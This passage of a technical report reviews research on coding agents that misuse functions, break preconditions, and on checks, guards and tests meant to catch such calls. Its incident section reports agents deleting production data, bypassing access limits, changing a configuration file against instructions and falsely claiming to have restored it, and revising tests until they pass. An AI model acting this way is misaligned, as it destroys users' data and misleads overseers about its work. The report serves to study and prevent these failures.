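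The students' overall performance barely changed. The most experienced students seemed to do better with misleading names, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and traced the code. But the published percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, and that sample is too small to rule out luck. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in today's coding agents.

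### Losing the purpose or losing a memory

*When Names Disappear* (2025), by Le, Pham and colleagues, tested larger models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly described a program as the game Minesweeper. After the program's names were changed, it described the changes to a grid line by line and never identified the game. On a set of programs that originally had descriptive names, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score for summarising them from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's score fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

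GPT-4o lost only 3.3 points on solutions to programming competitions, where variables often have names like `a` and `n` anyway. Competition problems usually have a recognisable algorithm, whereas changing the names in everyday code may remove the only indication of its purpose.

Names shouldn't matter at all when a model predicts what a program will return, because they don't affect the result. They did matter, but not in the way one might expect from Face/Off. GPT-4o's accuracy on competition programs was:

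| Names | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% |
| Neutral | 75.5% |
| Hard to tell apart, such as long rows of similar characters | 68.7% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 72.1% |
| Misleading | 82.3% |

In this small sample of 96 competition programs, misleading names had almost no effect on the models' performance. Names that looked alike reduced it the most for all four models. Part of the problem may therefore be keeping track of which variable is which, which people would also find difficult.

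Le and colleagues also tested whether models were remembering answers by giving programs new inputs for which the original answers were wrong. GPT-4o still returned the old answer for 13 competition programs with the original names, five with look-alike names, and two with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall answers it had seen before. Renaming can therefore lower a score by making an answer harder to recall, even if the model never used the names to understand the code.

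### DeepSeek-R1 and anonymous functions

In one experiment, anonymous function names made little difference. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (*Seeking Specifications*, April 2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write preconditions and postconditions for 50 short C programs. In some versions they replaced the function names with placeholders, and in some they inserted bugs.

The model failed to work out a program's purpose in only three of nearly 600 attempts, all on programs with both a placeholder name and a bug. On textbook programs such as binary search, it noticed the bug in 47 of 60 attempts with the original function names and 50 of 60 without them.

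This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The placeholders were neutral, and most of Face/Off's older models also coped with neutral names when they only had to choose between two descriptions. Granberry and colleagues didn't test misleading names. They also used many famous programs that a model could recognise from the code itself, and DeepSeek-R1 once identified a well-known inverse square root algorithm.

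In another of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 identified a possible semantic precondition without help from the function's name. The function, called `g`, looked for a value in a list. From the program's code and some test results, the model concluded that `g` might expect a sorted list, although the code didn't check for this. An agent that saw only the signature of `g` would have had much less evidence.

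### Why agents might rely on names

These experiments suggest an explanation for some of the calls in the earlier sections. It has four steps, and some have more evidence behind them than others:

1. In the code that models learn from, names usually predict behaviour. Programmers generally name functions after what they do, so this is hardly in doubt. That models trust names because of it is a hypothesis, as Shen and colleagues say themselves. There is some support from small models that they trained further on code with neutral names. One of them, CodeT5, then summarised code with misleading names better (14.95 instead of 11.69 on a measure of overlap with human summaries) but code with its original names worse (20.85 instead of 22.64).
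2. When a name conflicts with the code, models sometimes follow the name. Experiments have shown this for older large models and small reasoning models, even with the code in the prompt. They haven't shown it for the strongest current models.
3. The body of a called function is often not in the agent's prompt. The tools described in the first section can return just a signature, and a service such as Railway may give its customers an API but not the code behind it. How often agents call functions they haven't read is unknown. That they then guess the behaviour from the name is plausible but remains conjecture.
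4. A call that succeeds often gives no sign of error. This is certain when the call breaks only a condition of appropriate use. A further possibility is that training reinforces such calls when the tests still pass, but these experiments provide no evidence of that.

A more general version of the third step, that models often guess when they lack a fact, has better evidence. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update programs that used invented libraries. Without access to the files or the libraries' rules, the models met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 attempts. When the prompt included both, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

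Models that lacked a fact often guessed a value or made up a file. Some always reported that they couldn't continue, while others never did. Mohammadi and colleagues weren't testing whether names caused the guesses, so they couldn't have learned that from these results.

The explanation also doesn't fully account for several of the incidents, such as those with `volumeDelete` and `terraform destroy`, because the commands' names were accurate. An agent could have correctly inferred from the names what these commands do, but it would still have needed to know what they would act on. The renaming experiments mostly test whether a model knows what code does, whereas a semantic precondition determines whether a particular call is right. The explanation fits `prisma migrate diff` better, because the command's name suggests a harmless comparison.

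An experiment could use the online shop from the first section to test the missing link. One group of agents would see the function as `delete_customer`, and another as `delete_customer_with_closed_invoices`. Half of each group would also have the nightly job in their prompt, which shows that the invoices must be closed first. If the longer name made agents close the invoices more often, but only when they couldn't see the job, that would suggest they use names in place of code they haven't read. If the name made no difference, that would be evidence against the explanation.

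### Agents that can open files and run code

Most of these tests gave a model a piece of code and asked one question, but a coding agent that is unsure what `total` does can open the function, look for its callers, or run it on the numbers 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4o-mini's 23.89% error rate with misleading names therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent would misuse a function. The names were also much worse than those in most real code.

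But the tests were easier than an agent's work in one respect, because the model didn't have to find the code or decide to open it. An agent may rely on a familiar name and never open the code. We don't know whether agents do better or worse than these scores suggest.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide some evidence about agents with tools. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, most of them bugs. A program between the agent and the code translated the names in both directions, so the agent saw new names while the original code ran underneath. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. The agents solved fewer problems and took more actions:

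| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

When the researchers combined the new names with other changes to the code and the problem descriptions, agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the code. One agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, but submitted the same fix. So an agent can sometimes make up for unfamiliar names by reading more.

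Memory may explain much of the drop in solved problems. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models parts of each problem description without the code. For more than 65% of the problems, each model recalled details such as the names of the affected files or the repair itself. They then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the original code and 19 with the changed code. With so few solved, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

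Misleading names can affect agents even when they have access to tools. *NameTrap* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, tested six coding agents and found that misleading names led to insecure code more often than random or neutral names did.

These results also don't measure how often agents break semantic preconditions. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved if its tests pass, but faulty code can pass tests, as the delete button in the first section did.

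An agent also can't safely run every function to find out what it does. It can try `total` on three numbers without harming anything, but trying `volumeDelete` on a real volume would delete the data.

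## How often models misuse functions that exist

In published tests, the leading models of the time misused existing functions in about a third to more than two thirds of the programs they wrote. Most of these models wrote a short program in one attempt, with no codebase to read and no chance to run the result. The studies define misuse differently, and some count calls that would do no harm. None of the tests could have included a mistake like the deletion of PocketOS's volume.

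### Eighteen Java functions and 41 rules

Zhong and Wang (2023), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, gave several models 1,208 questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Each question involved one of 18 Java functions, which the prompt named. The researchers used 41 rules for calling these functions, of three kinds:

- **A check before the call.** For example, a program should call `File.exists()` before `File.createNewFile()`.
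- **An order of calls.** A program that writes to a file should close it afterwards.
- **A control structure around the call.** If a call can fail, it should be inside a `try` block so that the program can catch the error.

A checking program turned each answer into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and listed the calls and control structures in order. It then compared this list with the rule for the function. Suppose the two look like this:

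| | Steps |
|---|---|
| Rule | `try`, open the file, write, close, `catch` |
| Answer | open the file, write, close |

The answer and the rule share at most three steps in the same order, but the rule has five, so the checker reports a misuse.

By this measure, 62% of GPT-4's answers contained a misuse, as did 69% of its answers that compiled. The older GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, at 50% and 63%. Llama 2's rate was only 0.66% because most of its answers contained no code.

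These figures don't show that GPT-4 was worse than people, because Zhong and Wang kept only questions for which the human answer contained a misuse. They cite a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues that found misuse in 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers.

Some of the rules are also stricter than Java requires. If the file already exists, `createNewFile()` leaves it alone and returns false, so calling `exists()` first is unnecessary. An answer without that call still counts as a misuse, although Meyer would have objected to the duplicate check. An answer can also follow a rule and still miss an error. One rule requires a `try` block around `PrintWriter.write`, but this function doesn't raise an error when the disk is full, so the program has to call `checkError()` to detect the failure.

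When Zhong and Wang added a correct example of the same function to the prompt, misuse fell from 62% to 49% of GPT-4's answers and from 50% to 31% of GPT-3.5's. Giving GPT-3.5 the rules for using the function in words instead didn't help, with misuse at 52%. ChatGPT had translated those rules from symbols, so poor wording may be part of the reason.

### Security functions from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

A program that misuses a security function often appears to work. Consider this Java line, which creates an encryption key:

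```java
Key key = new SecretKeySpec("MyFixedSecretKey".getBytes(), "AES");
```

The key has the right type and length, and the program can encrypt a message and decrypt it again, so a simple test passes. But anyone who sees the source code can read the messages. In the usual notation:

{nobody else can learn or guess `key`} `encrypt(message, key)` {only people with the key can read the message}

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, found many fixed keys of this kind in GPT-4's code. They gave the model 48 tasks covering five security APIs, repeated each task 30 times, and didn't tell it to write secure code. After they discarded answers that didn't compile or used the wrong API, 946 programs remained.

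About 70% of these programs contained a misuse. The rate was 62% for encryption and related functions, 85% for secure connections, and 100% for both Google's login service and fingerprint checks. For the first two groups, the researchers ran a detection tool called CryptoGuard and checked its findings by hand. They reviewed the other two groups entirely by hand. The manual work mattered because CryptoGuard had found only 49% of the misuses in an earlier test.

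The misuse rate for encryption was close to that of human programmers. An earlier analysis found that 64% of the uses of the same API in open-source Java projects were misuses. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned its mistakes from such code.

In 2026, another group repeated the tasks on encryption and secure connections with newer models. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, also tested whether extra information in the prompt would help. For each task, a search program picked five passages from one kind of source. These are the proportions of usable programs in which the researchers found a misuse:

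| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| The task and API documentation | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| The task and code examples | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| The task and descriptions of common misuses | 29.5% | 0% |

Examples appeared to help both models more than documentation did, but this difference is uncertain because there were only 12 kinds of task. The descriptions covered the same misuses that the researchers were looking for, which makes the 0% less impressive. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not cover mistakes outside their list.

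A simple instruction to write secure code reduced GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 19 percentage points. This suggests that the model could often write a safer version of the program but didn't unless asked. It still struggled mainly with deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening secure connections. These tasks involve several decisions not mentioned in the request, such as where the password should come from.

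GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these studies, but Lu and colleagues turned its reasoning off and gave it one attempt, without letting it compile or run the program. A coding agent using the same model might do better because it would see compiler errors, although using a fixed key doesn't cause any.

### Four types of misuse in code from GitHub

Zhuo and colleagues took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java function calls from human-written code on GitHub and hid either the function's name or its arguments. StarCoder-7B and a 2024 version of GitHub Copilot filled in the missing parts, producing 24,000 outputs.

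An output counted as correct if it had the same structure as the original code. Two annotators examined outputs that didn't match, judged some of them acceptable and sorted the rest into four types. These are the shares for Copilot:

| Judgement | Function names: Java, Python | Arguments: Java, Python | Could it be a precondition error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: a real function or argument that doesn't suit the task | 22%, 25% | 4%, 6% | Perhaps, for arguments |
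| Hallucination: something that doesn't exist | 29%, 33% | 39%, 25% | No |
| Missing item: a required call or argument is absent | 12.5%, 7.7% | 15%, 29% | Sometimes |
| Redundancy: an unnecessary call or argument | 12%, 7% | 7%, 12% | Sometimes |
| Acceptable | 24.5%, 27.3% | 35%, 28% | No error |

The last column uses this report's definitions, because Zhuo and colleagues didn't look for precondition errors. Passing the wrong argument can be a precondition error, as when `send_invoice` gets the seller's id instead of the buyer's, though choosing the wrong function doesn't count as one.

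Missing items include both compile errors and precondition errors. The study's example is a Java call without one of its required arguments, which the compiler would reject. Using a `Cipher` object to encrypt without first calling `init()` would compile but violate a precondition.

Redundancy also covers both calls that are merely unnecessary and calls that break a precondition. In the study's example, the model adds a call to `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which has already initialised the object. The extra call may only waste time, but if the object allows just one initialisation, it breaks a precondition, much like closing the same connection twice.

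Copilot's output differed from the original in 35–47% of cases, depending on the language and the task. Roughly 3–10% of all its outputs had missing items. The study doesn't separate missing calls from missing arguments, so the share of precondition errors could be much smaller.

The paper's headline totals need correcting. Its abstract reports 3,892 misuses of function names and 2,560 of arguments, but its diagrams suggest a different reading. They show how many gaps at least one model filled differently from the original:

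| | Function names | Arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,844 | 2,048 | 3,892 |
| Python | 1,279 | 1,281 | 2,560 |

The totals seem to be for the two languages, not for names and arguments. They also seem to include outputs the annotators judged acceptable, so the number of actual misuses would be lower.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examined functions that had changed in recent versions of their libraries. It reports that models sometimes chose the correct new function but still produced a program that failed when it ran. More than half of these failures came from using the function incorrectly, mainly because of wrong arguments and false assumptions about what the function did. Such assumptions can easily lead a model to break a precondition, but the figure leaves out mistakes that didn't make a program fail.

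### Repairing misuse with Dr.Fix

Zhuo and colleagues also developed a repair method, Dr.Fix, which prompts a language model in four stages:

1. Find any misuse in a piece of code.
2. Assign it to one of the four types.
3. Explain why the call is wrong.
4. Propose a correction.

When GPT-4o was simply asked to fix any misuse it found, it scored 31 for reproducing the original code on Python function names and 11 on Python arguments. With Dr.Fix, it scored 71 and 38. With the four misuse types left out of Dr.Fix, it still scored 66 and 34, so most of the gain probably came from having the model explain the problem before fixing it.

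The method also suggested unnecessary corrections to correct code. GPT-4o identified 84% of correct snippets as needing no fix, but Llama 3.1 identified only 46%.

Dr.Fix works from a snippet of code. It might detect a missing `init()`, but it couldn't have detected that Maria's Terraform state file listed the live database, because that information wasn't in the code.

### Incident reports about coding agents

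*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies harm from the everyday use of coding agents. It draws on 16,586 issues, mostly problem reports from users, from the GitHub pages of 13 models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, narrowing the set to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those.

The researchers then sorted the incidents into 33 categories. One incident could belong to several. These categories are the most relevant here:

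| Category | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | 221 | Ignoring what the user asked for or ruled out |
| Destructive operations | 134 | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | Getting around access limits |
| Environment corruption | 24 | Breaking the computer's setup or the deployment process |
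| API hallucination | 10 | Calling an invented function in a real library |
| API misuse | 9 | Calling a real function with wrong types, swapped arguments or faulty logic |

Agents may break preconditions more often than the last row suggests. The PocketOS agent gave `volumeDelete` an argument of the right type, and the study would probably have classed the result as a destructive operation. But that category also includes deletions where the agent had correctly identified the target. The DataTalks.Club deletion might not fit that category, because Grigorev had agreed to `terraform destroy`.

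In one of the study's main examples, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs programs on Cloudflare's servers, without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway and falsely claimed to have restored it. It also added a real Amazon storage library without checking that it would work on Cloudflare. The library needed a component called `DOMParser`, which wasn't available there, and the system crashed.

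Changing the configuration file violated the instruction. Adding the library broke a precondition about the surrounding environment, and would have done so even if the developer had given no instructions. Both errors appear in the same report, so a count of incidents can't separate them.

In another case, Claude Code set up a database on Microsoft's cloud service that cost $375 a month, for a dataset of only 35 MB. The developer noticed six months later, with a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The agent had created a working database but hadn't checked whether the data needed one that large. The study's category for excessive resources contains only this incident and one other.

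Al Hasan and Biswas also tried to identify causes, and found that misconfigured tools and APIs contributed to 134 incidents, often because an agent relied on its training instead of checking the system it was working on. That seems closer to a precondition error than any of the categories above. But public reports rarely include a full session log, and the evidence the study quotes for its causes includes agents' explanations of their own behaviour, which are weak evidence, as the PocketOS case showed.

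The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring a system. Developers may use agents more often for these tasks, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean the tasks are riskier.

### Why these figures do not give a rate

The incident study cannot be used to calculate the rate of precondition errors per call, because it includes only some of the errors and does not give the total number of calls. If the 13 tools had run 10 million sessions, 547 incidents would be one for about every 18,000 sessions. With 100 million sessions, they would be one for about every 183,000. Both figures would leave out unreported incidents.

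Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas assigned 47 category labels to incidents from June 2025 and 100 to incidents from July. Agents may have become more dangerous in July, or more people may have used them.

The tests of models do have a denominator, but they count something other than precondition errors. Each method can count a correct call as an error and miss a wrong one:

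| Method | Could count as an error | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking code against usage rules | `createNewFile()` without a call to `exists()` | Writing to the wrong file |
| Looking for known security mistakes | A fixed key in a program that encrypts only test data | Sending encrypted data to the wrong customer |
| Comparing with human code | A better call than the original author's | A mistake copied from the original |
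| Collecting incident reports | Files reported lost that turn up later, as Gupta's reportedly did | Damage that nobody has noticed |

The third method needs particular caution because it can count a safer call as a mismatch. If the original program calls `requests.get(url)` to download a page and the model writes `requests.get(url, timeout=10)`, the two don't match, but the model's version is usually safer because it won't wait forever for a server that doesn't answer. Zhuo and colleagues dealt with some such cases by having people review the mismatches, but they accepted every exact match as correct.

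The calls in the tests also differ from those in everyday work. Zhong and Wang chose functions that programmers often misuse, and Zhuo and colleagues limited how often the same function could appear. In everyday work, an agent makes many harmless calls, such as reading a file, so its error rate per call could be much lower than in the tests. But the tests contained no production databases, state files or unwritten company rules, so they left out many of the preconditions that matter most for agents. We don't know which difference has the larger effect.

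The older figures are also out of date, because developers have moved on from GPT-4, StarCoder-7B and the 2024 version of Copilot. Newer models can have much lower misuse rates. In the security studies, GPT-4 misused the encryption API in 62% of programs and the secure-connection API in 85%, while GPT-5.5's rate for the two together was 36.6%.

Even a perfect count of broken preconditions would leave out calls that worked by luck. Suppose an agent deletes 100 cloud volumes without checking which environment each belongs to, and one holds production data. The agent has made one precondition error but 100 unchecked deletions. The count of unchecked deletions is a better guide to whether to trust the agent elsewhere, because another company may have far more production volumes mixed in with its test volumes.

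Researchers could measure both numbers by recording ordinary agent sessions and randomly sampling the calls that change something. For each call, they would check whether its preconditions held and whether the agent had seen evidence that they did. They could answer much of the second question from the session log. The first would often require somebody who knows the system, since a log wouldn't show a rule like the online shop's requirement to keep customer records for seven years.

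## Detecting a call whose preconditions do not hold

A check can act before the code runs, at the moment of the call, or afterwards. An early check can prevent damage, but whether a call is right often depends on facts that are not in the code, such as which database a setting points to. A later check can use those facts, but the call may already have emptied the database.

### Types that record ownership or state

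The online shop's `delete_customer` takes a `CustomerId`, so the type checker accepts the call for any customer. The shop could instead require an object that only `close_invoices` returns:

```python
def close_invoices(id: CustomerId) -> ClosedAccount: ...
def delete_customer(account: ClosedAccount) -> None: ...
```

This expresses a typestate in ordinary types. The delete button's call now fails the type check because `customer.id` is not a `ClosedAccount`, and searching for `ClosedAccount` leads the agent to `close_invoices`.

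The agent will probably fix the error by closing the invoices first. The button can still break the seven-year rule, because nobody put that rule into the types. The `ClosedAccount` object can also go out of date. If the customer places an order after `close_invoices` returns, the old object still passes the type check.

Once a function takes ownership of an object, Rust's compiler similarly rejects any later use of it by the caller. Bun's pipe error was possible because `close` only borrowed the pipe. If `close` had taken ownership, Rust would not have freed the pipe at the end of the caller's block, and one careful implementation of `close` would have protected every call site.

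### Rules that a program can check

Static analysis can compare code with a written rule. The shop's rule might be that only `retention.py` may call `delete_customer`. A checker would search the syntax tree of every file for calls with that name and report any outside `retention.py`. This would catch the delete button's call, although the rule mentions neither invoices nor the seven years. It would miss the deletion if an agent wrote `db.customers.delete(id)` directly.

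A program can check shell commands in the same way before an agent runs them. Wisp's agent gave `$PROD` as both the database to compare and the shadow database, so a rule against using one address for both would have stopped the command. The rule would miss the error if the same database had two addresses.

Somebody has to write such rules, and Zhuo and colleagues note that specifications of this kind are often incomplete and hard to obtain.

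### Detectors that learn from other call sites

Some detectors infer the rules instead. They collect many uses of the same functions, find the steps that usually occur together, and report code that departs from the pattern. If 50 places in a project call `hasNext()` before taking the next item from a Java iterator and one place doesn't, the detector reports that place.

Amann and colleagues tested four of these detectors on Java projects. Precision is the share of a detector's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of the actual misuses that it finds:

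| Detector | Precision of its top 20 warnings per project | Recall in real projects | Recall with 50 copies of the correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADET | 10.3% | 5.7% | 23.4% |
| GROUMINER | 0% | 0% | 48.4% |
| DMMC | 9.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| TIKANGA | 11.4% | 13.2% | 20.3% |

Even the low recall measured in real projects is an overestimate, because 14 of the 53 misuses came from the detectors' own warnings in the precision test. The four detectors found only two of the 39 misuses that the researchers already knew about. Both were in DMMC's list of warnings, ranked 309th and 613th.

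Unusual but correct code caused about a third of the false alarms. For example, two detectors learned that programs normally read both the key and the value of a map entry, and reported code that needed only one of them. Other false alarms came from code that did the right thing in another way, such as checking that a list isn't empty instead of calling `hasNext()`.

The last column suggests that a shortage of examples caused much of the problem, although even with 50 correct copies the best detector missed half of the misuses. A company's own functions have even fewer examples. `delete_customer` has one call site, which is not enough to establish a pattern. If several agents copied the delete button's mistake, the wrong usage would become the normal one.

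### Language models as misuse detectors

A language model can read a rule in the documentation, so it doesn't need 50 examples. Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi (2025), in *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries*, tested this on 38 misuses and a corrected version of each. One misuse involves `SimpleImputer`, which fills gaps in a table. With the setting `"mean"`, it replaces each missing value with the average of its column, but it drops any column that has no values. In this case the second column is empty, so a later line that reads it fails. The same code works if that column contains even one number, so whether the call is correct depends on the data.

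The researchers gave the models the code, the relevant sentence from the documentation and a sample of the data. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, found 66.67% of the misuses, and 56.52% of its warnings were right. With the code alone, the figures were 56.41% and 48.89%. Information about the data helped only when combined with the documented rule.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which rule matters. When GPT-4o had to request the information itself, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 55.70% to 48.65%. Only 26 of its 111 documentation requests were for the function in question.

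These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. But half of the test programs contained a misuse. Misuses are much rarer in ordinary code, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false.

LLMAPIDet, an earlier tool, matched code against rules that a model had extracted from past repairs. It found none of the 38 misuses when its rules came from other libraries.

### Review by a second model

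A reviewing Claude found the error in Bun's pipe before anyone merged the change. Larger tests of review are less encouraging. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 proposed code changes, and no model found more than 31% of the issues the humans had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects. One product, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judges a reviewer by its comments can therefore badly overestimate how many defects it finds.

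A second review adds most when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter, but if they miss the same ones, they still miss half. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family tend to miss the same errors because they share training data. It also argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. A reviewer that sees only the delete button cannot learn about the seven-year requirement, even if it comes from a different model family.

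*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect of mixing models when reviewing text for errors. Thirty texts by Claude, ten of them code, contained 150 planted errors. Together, one review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. The comparison is hard to verify because the original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist.

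### Assertions at the call

An assertion is a check that runs with the program and stops it if a condition is false. The shop could put both of its conditions into the function:

```python
def delete_customer(id: CustomerId) -> None:
    if has_open_invoice(id):
        raise ValueError("close this customer's invoices first")
    if last_purchase(id) > seven_years_ago():
        raise ValueError("the shop must keep this record for seven years")
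    db.customers.delete(id)
```

This protects against every caller, and an agent that opens the function can read both rules. The checks use `if` because Python skips `assert` statements under the `-O` option.

Another program could still create an invoice between the check and the deletion. The usual remedy is a transaction, which makes the database treat several steps as one, but an ordinary transaction can't cover the shop's two separate databases.

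### Looking up the real target

No assertion inside Railway's API could have recognised which volume PocketOS wanted to delete. For a condition of appropriate use, the caller has to find out what the target actually is and compare it with the intention:

| What the command contains | What to look up |
|---|---|
| A relative path | The full path, and whether it is a folder |
| A database setting | The server and database at the other end of the connection |
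| A volume ID | The environments that use the volume |
| A Terraform state file | The identifiers of the resources, and when the cloud service created them |

The last row needs care because `terraform state list` prints only names, and Maria could not have told which database was live from the identifiers that `terraform show` adds. She could have told from the creation dates, because the duplicates are a few hours old and the live database is older.

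A label inside the resource is more reliable than one in a setting. If the production database stores the label "production" in a table, a script can read it over the same connection it is about to use, so it can detect production even when the address in `.env` is wrong.

### Dry runs and confirmations

In a dry run, a command reports what it would do without doing it. `terraform plan -destroy` lists everything that `terraform destroy` would delete. Terraform can also save the plan to a file and later carry out exactly that plan. If the state file has changed in the meantime, Terraform rejects it. So if Claude had saved a plan for deleting Grigorev's duplicates before it unpacked the archive, replacing the state file would have invalidated the plan.

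If a command has no dry run, an agent may preview its effects with a different command, and the two may treat symbolic links differently. On Linux, `find mirror` lists a symbolic link called `data` but not the files in the directory it points to, so the list would look harmless even though `rm -r mirror/data/*` deletes those files.

The number of files listed can itself be a warning. When Claude Code deleted files through junctions, a dry run that followed the junctions would have listed more than seven times as many files as Claude Code meant to delete.

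A request for confirmation can include the same facts. For PocketOS, it could have read:

> Delete volume 3d2c42fb? Environment: production. Last write: 4 seconds ago.

A program has to look up the details of the volume for the approval message. If the agent writes the message, it will repeat its own mistake about the volume, and the person will think they are approving the deletion of a staging volume. Even an accurate message helps only if the person reads it, and they are less likely to do so if the agent asks for approval every minute.

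### A guard for recursive deletion

The following function deletes a folder and its contents, but only inside a folder that a person has set aside for this. `resolve` returns a full path after following every link and every `..`.

```
guarded_delete(target, allowed):
    root = resolve(allowed)
    top = resolve(target)
    if top is not strictly inside root:
        refuse("the target is " + top)

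    folders = [top]
    others = []
    for folder in folders:              # the list grows during the loop
        for entry in contents(folder):
            real = resolve(entry)
            if real is not inside root:
                refuse(entry + " leads to " + real)
            if entry is a folder and real == entry:
                add entry to folders
            else:
                add entry to others     # a file, or a link that stays inside root

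    remove each entry in others, without following links
    remove each folder in folders, in reverse order
```

The comparison `real == entry` replaces the test for symbolic links that failed in the earlier `empty` function. A real folder resolves to its own path, but a symbolic link or junction resolves to a different one.

Suppose that the allowed folder is `C:\test` and that `C:\test\mirror\data` is a junction to `C:\live\data`:

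| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| `C:\test\mirror` | Refuses, because `C:\test\mirror\data` leads to `C:\live\data` |
| `C:\test\mirror\data` | Refuses, because the target is `C:\live\data` |
| `C:\test\..\live` | Refuses, because the target is `C:\live` |
| `C:\test` | Refuses, because this is the allowed folder itself |
| `C:\test-old` | Refuses, if `inside` compares whole folder names and not just the first characters |
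| `C:\test\cache`, which has no links | Deletes the folder |

The function inspects everything before it deletes anything, so a refusal leaves all the files in place. Removing the junction and carrying on would also have kept the live files safe, but the agent learns from the refusal that part of the mirror is not a copy. However, the guard raises some false alarms. For example, it would refuse to delete a Python virtual environment on Linux, because these normally contain a link to the system's Python program.

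The guard has several gaps:

- An agent can bypass it with `rm` or its own code, unless the operating system also denies it write access to the live files.
- An agent that chooses `allowed` itself can choose the whole disk.
- Another program could replace a folder with a link between the inspection and the deletion.
- On Linux, a bind mount makes a folder appear in a second place without a link, so its path resolves to itself.
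- The only copy of somebody's thesis may be inside the allowed folder.

### Reading back the result

After a call, an agent can check whether the result is what it expected. Gemini CLI could have moved one file, looked for it in the new folder, and moved the rest only if it was there. When a command can handle items separately, trying it on one item first limits any loss to that item.

The check needs something independent to compare against. Wisp's agent had no such reference when it reported that production was healthy. Row counts for each table, recorded before the command ran, would have revealed the loss.

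### Why tests often pass

A test runs the call and compares the result with what the test's author expects. If an agent that misunderstands the function writes the test, the expected result can contain the same mistake. The test of the delete button passed because its customer had no invoices, and an agent that doesn't know about the rule has no reason to add one to the test.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models on short programming tasks. They collected faulty programs that the models had written and asked the models for tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, and tests written independently of it exposed 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers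 had excluded the easiest ones to find.

A test can also make a fault harder to repair. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) inserted small faults into 145 changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's existing tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote new tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 2.4–4.8% of these tests revealed the fault. Another 8.4–16.9% passed with the fault and failed without it, so a programmer who later corrected the code would see these tests fail.

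In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The new test required that error. The procedure encouraged such results because the model revised each test until it passed or attempts ran out. Other test generators work the same way, as does an agent that keeps editing a test until it passes.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports better results for agents' tests. The tests that agents added to their patches caught 68.1% of inserted bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. The two findings are compatible because the researchers inserted these bugs after the agents had written their tests, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its tests for code that was already faulty. Agents' tests can therefore catch bugs introduced later and still be poor at exposing a misunderstanding that the agent had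 from the start.

Many passing tests also have nothing to do with the problem at hand. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while repairing bugs, and repeated each one on the original code and on the developers' own repair. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the bug was gone, mostly because they also passed on the original code. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted its work with no better evidence than such checks.

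Telling the agent when a check would also have passed on the old code reduced the share of submissions with such checks by 7.8 percentage points more than a general reminder did, but had no detectable effect on how many bugs the agent fixed.

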